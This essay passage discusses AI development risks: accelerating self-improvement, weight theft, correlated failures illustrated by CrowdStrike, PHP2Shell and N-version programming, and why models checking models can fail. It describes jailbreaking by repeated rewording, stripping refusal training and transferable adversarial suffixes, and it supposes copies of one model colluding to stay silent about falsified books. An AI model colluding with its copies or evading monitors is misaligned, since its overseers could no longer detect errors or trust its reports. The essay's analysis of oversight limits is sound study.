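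Even so, AI help seems to have substantially sped up the development of better AI, which Eurisko never did. Tallinn was right that developers would use their own systems as programmers. Programming was among the first kinds of skilled work that AI companies gave their models on a large scale. Karnofsky had expected the owner of a powerful AI to ask first for medical advances or weapons, and thought improving the AI itself would probably not be the easiest gain.

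A single doubling in pace doesn't show whether r is above 1. Finding out requires measuring whether each new generation of models speeds up the next by more than the previous generation did. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the material METR couldn't describe included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. People outside Anthropic lack the figures to calculate how close AI development is to the threshold, as Fermi's team could for its pile.

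People still direct the process. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers had seen "signs of life". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

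The two parts of Karnofsky's claim are connected. Improvement has been gradual partly because people had to think of the changes and check them. Chen and Stratton's reviewers slow down software production, and they also decide which changes to accept. A company that lets AI do the reviewing could raise r, but it would give up some of that control. Drexler thinks people can avoid this trade-off in basic research by guiding and monitoring it from outside the central loop, without approving every step. Under this arrangement, people would still direct the research if they could tell when it was going wrong and had time to stop it.

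## Copying and shared flaws

A company that has trained a better model can copy the file of weights for each customer instead of training the model again. Nearly everyone expects AGI to keep this property of past software. Most people also expect it to be fast, to work over networks, and to be easy to edit, save and restore. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists copying, speed, self-modification, co-operation and the transfer of skills among a digital mind's advantages over people. The third chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a similar list. Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the processors of the time ran at about 2 billion cycles a second. That ratio doesn't measure how much faster an AI would think, because a processor does very little in one cycle.

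The same properties help developers, and they also help thieves and spread mistakes.

### What a copy costs

Whoever can afford to train an AGI will probably be able to run a great many copies of it. Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text, while producing a token takes about two. So if a company's chips spent 90 days training a model on 15 trillion tokens, they could produce up to 45 trillion tokens in the next 90 days. At 10 tokens a second each, that is about 580,000 copies running continuously. A real service would run fewer, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train.

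Stealing an AGI's weights could be quick. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send at a gigabit per second. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Running a stolen copy is harder. Holding a terabyte of weights in memory takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, whereas Morris's worm ran on ordinary university computers. A stolen AGI would therefore spread more slowly than a worm, unless it became much smaller or could get into data centres.

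Saved states are useful to testers, who can put a model in the same situation a thousand times, changing one detail each time, without it remembering the earlier tests. An attacker with a downloaded model can do the same until some wording gets past its safeguards. Attackers can also edit the model. Developers can retrain a model to refuse dangerous requests, but in 2023 Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed most of that training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

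Training one model on another's output to transfer skills can also transfer unwanted traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different originals, so models with a shared origin seem most likely to pass on traits that nobody can see in the data.

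Bostrom and Sotala both count it as an advantage that copies can co-operate easily, since they can share the same goals. This co-operation could be a disadvantage for the people in charge of them. When a manager asks an accountant to falsify the books, a colleague may report it. If all the accountants are copies of one model, whatever leads one to go along with the request may well lead the others to keep quiet.

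### One flaw on millions of machines

CrowdStrike, a security company, sells a program called Falcon that runs in the core of Windows and regularly receives small files describing new kinds of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a file that crashed computers running Falcon. CrowdStrike later found that one part of Falcon expected 21 inputs but another supplied only 20. Earlier files and the tests had accepted any value for the last input, so Falcon had never tried to read it. The new file required a particular value, so Falcon tried to read the missing input from past the end of the list, which crashed Windows.

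CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, according to Microsoft. But many belonged to hospitals, banks and airlines, and Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. Most of the crashed machines couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. About 97% of Falcon installations were running again after six days. Some customers had set Falcon to stay a version or two behind the latest, but that setting didn't apply to these files. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages.

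PHP, a programming language that runs on some 70% of websites, had a security emergency in October 2026. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, had been in the language for more than a decade. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that one of them could occur when a request used up PHP's memory allowance at the wrong moment. PHP could then leave some data half-built and later treat it as valid, which an attacker could use to run programs on the server. A developer had noticed the first signs in 2024, but the security team couldn't agree on a repair, and nobody then knew of a way to exploit the flaw. Researchers using AI found a way to exploit it in August 2026.

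The maintainers gave large web hosts the repair early and released it to everyone on 21 October. The network company Cloudflare recorded thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by the next day (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Japanese banks and airlines took services offline, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no attack succeed by then. Whittaker thinks that the early repairs helped and that the flaws were hard to exploit, though Amazon says attackers began probing for them four days before the announcement.

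Repairing the remaining servers has been slow. Cran (2026), in *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619*, found that 73.5% of internet services that disclose their PHP version ran version 8.1 or older. PHP issued no finished release for those versions, only corrected source code for three of them, which owners or their suppliers had to build themselves. Many firewalls and phone systems also contain their own copy of PHP, which their owners may not know about. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reported on 19 November that PHP had corrected an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that reopened the same attack path.

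In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The 70% figure overstates the danger, since it counts sites that use PHP, and how easily an attacker could break in depended on how each server was set up. But the industry's reaction is part of the reason there were no mass break-ins.

CrowdStrike could reach every customer at once, so its mistake spread in minutes and it could withdraw the file almost as fast. PHP's maintainers can't update anybody's server, so a mistake of theirs couldn't stop most of the web in an hour, but old flaws stay in use for years. A company that runs its own AI model can replace it for everyone, as CrowdStrike could, and can limit the damage from a bad update by giving it to a few users first. Published weights are more like PHP 8.1, because each owner decides whether to update.

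A shared flaw can be dangerous even when the average failure rate is low. Suppose 100,000 people each make a serious mistake on one working day in 1,000, independently of one another. About 100 will do so on any given day, and their colleagues can deal with it. Now suppose 100,000 copies of a system replace them, and the copies make the mistake only under a condition that affects them all at once, on one day in 1,000. The average is still 100 mistakes a day, but every copy fails on the same day, so none can help.

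### Twenty-seven versions of one program

One remedy is to use several versions of a program that fail at different times. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs, and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a million runs. Butler and Finelli warned against relying on this independence because of an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986.

Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million more. The versions were reliable, with six never failing and an average of about 700 failures per version in the million tests. But different versions failed on the same tests far too often.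 The figures below come from Knight and Leveson's published counts.

| Event | Expected per million tests if failures were independent | Observed per million tests |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of the 27 versions fail | About 126 | 1,255 |
| Two versions picked at random both fail | 0.4 | 13 |
| At least two of three versions picked at random fail | 1.1 | 37 |

The students hadn't copied from one another. Several had independently assumed, for example, that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with the rounding that the specification required. Supporters of the method objected that students working under looser rules than industry's might share more mistakes. A later NASA experiment, with 20 versions from four universities, also found that versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures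 were independent.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why this should happen. Let θ be the share of programmers whose version would fail on a particular input. For two programmers picked at random, the chance that both versions fail on a random input is

(average of θ)² + (variance of θ).

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that programmers work separately, that 1% of inputs are tricky, and that a tenth of programmers get those wrong while nobody gets the others wrong. Each version then fails, on average, once in 1,000 runs. Two versions fail together in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of runs, or once in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

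A vote among three versions would still have been about 19 times as reliable as a single version, failing about 37 times in a million instead of 700. But it would have been much less reliable than multiplying the versions' failure rates would suggest.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Language models from different companies have more in common than the students' programs did, because their developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more, but larger and more accurate models made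 similar errors even when from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

Part of this may come from errors in the tests. If the answer key is wrong, two models that are both right will appear to make the same mistake. Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test, contain errors. Such errors could account for a large share of the apparent mistakes of a model that scores 90%, and that share grows as models improve. So the trend among the best models is less certain than the general finding that models share errors.

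Models from different developers can share flaws that attackers can exploit. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used small open models to find strings of odd-looking text that made those models answer harmful requests. The same strings worked in 66% of attempts on Google's PaLM 2, whose weights the researchers had never seen, but in only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude 2. Adding a second model can therefore provide a real safeguard or almost none, and knowing who made it isn't enough to predict how much it will help.

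Models may find the same flaws as well as miss the same ones. The PHP Foundation writes that the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported the same underlying PHP flaw, both on 11 August. Calif was working in a programme with OpenAI, so the two searches probably shared tools. An attacker with a similar model might also have found the flaw that month.

Shared flaws limit how well one model can check another. Suppose two models each get 10% of four-option questions wrong, and a person reviews only the questions where they disagree. If their errors were independent and they chose wrong answers at random, they would give the same wrong answer on 0.1 × 0.1 × ⅓ of the questions, or about one in 300. But if the second model gets wrong half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the share is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3%. The person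 would miss nine times as many errors as the first calculation predicts. The figure of one half is only an illustration, and anyone relying on such a check would need to measure it on the work being checked.

A model acting as a judge may also be biased. Goel and colleagues found that such judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Using a copy of the model under test as the judge is riskier still. If training has left the model with bad behaviour that a certain phrase triggers, reading that phrase while checking the work may trigger the same behaviour in the copy.

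A checker can, however, use a different method from the model it checks. A model that wrongly judges its program correct can still run it and find that it crashes, and a proof checker doesn't share a language model's misconceptions, because it didn't learn from the same text. These checks work only for tasks with a definite standard. For other tasks, developers would want several AGIs that make different mistakes, but there may be only a few to choose from if training one is expensive enough.
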